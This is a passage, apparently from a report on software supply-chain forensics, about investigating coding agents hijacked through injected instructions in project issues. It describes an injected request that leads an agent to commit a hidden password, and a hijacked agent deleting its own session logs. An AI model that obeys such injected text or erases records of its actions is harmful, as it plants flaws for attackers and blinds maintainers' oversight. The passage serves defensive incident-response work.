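Investigators then have to work out what else the attacker touched, which took Collin two months in the xz case. A coding agent's session log could shorten this work considerably. If the log records which files and messages the agent read, which commands it ran and what it changed, an investigator can search for every session that included the attacker's text. Without such a log, the project may have to recheck everything the agent has done since the attacker first posted.

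A log could also help investigators tell whether a flaw was deliberate, which they often can't do from the code alone. An attacker who hijacks an agent writes their intention into the injected instructions. If investigators find a request for a hidden password in an issue, and then the password in the agent's next commit, they have strong evidence that the flaw was deliberate.

This evidence is easy to lose. A project may not keep session logs, and a hijacked agent that can run commands might delete any logs stored on its own machine. The attacker can edit the issue, as in the Cline case, and a public archive may not have kept the original. Records outside the agent's control are more dependable. Singh used GitHub's CI run logs to trace the HashiCorp attack, and the record that identifies the dforge-mcp attacker's commit is still in a public log.

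Identifying the attacker is no easier when the commit comes from a hijacked agent. Right9ctrl and Jia Tan left emails and commits, and Jia Tan also left more than two years of conversation, but investigators couldn't identify either of them. Someone who hijacks an agent may leave only one issue, posted from an account created for the purpose. The commit itself would lead to the agent's innocent user, who could be suspected instead of the attacker.

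The injected text can cause further damage after the project reverts the commit, because an agent may read the same issue again, even if it is closed. A maintainer has to remove the text from anywhere agents will read it, but should save a copy first, since it may be the best evidence of what happened.
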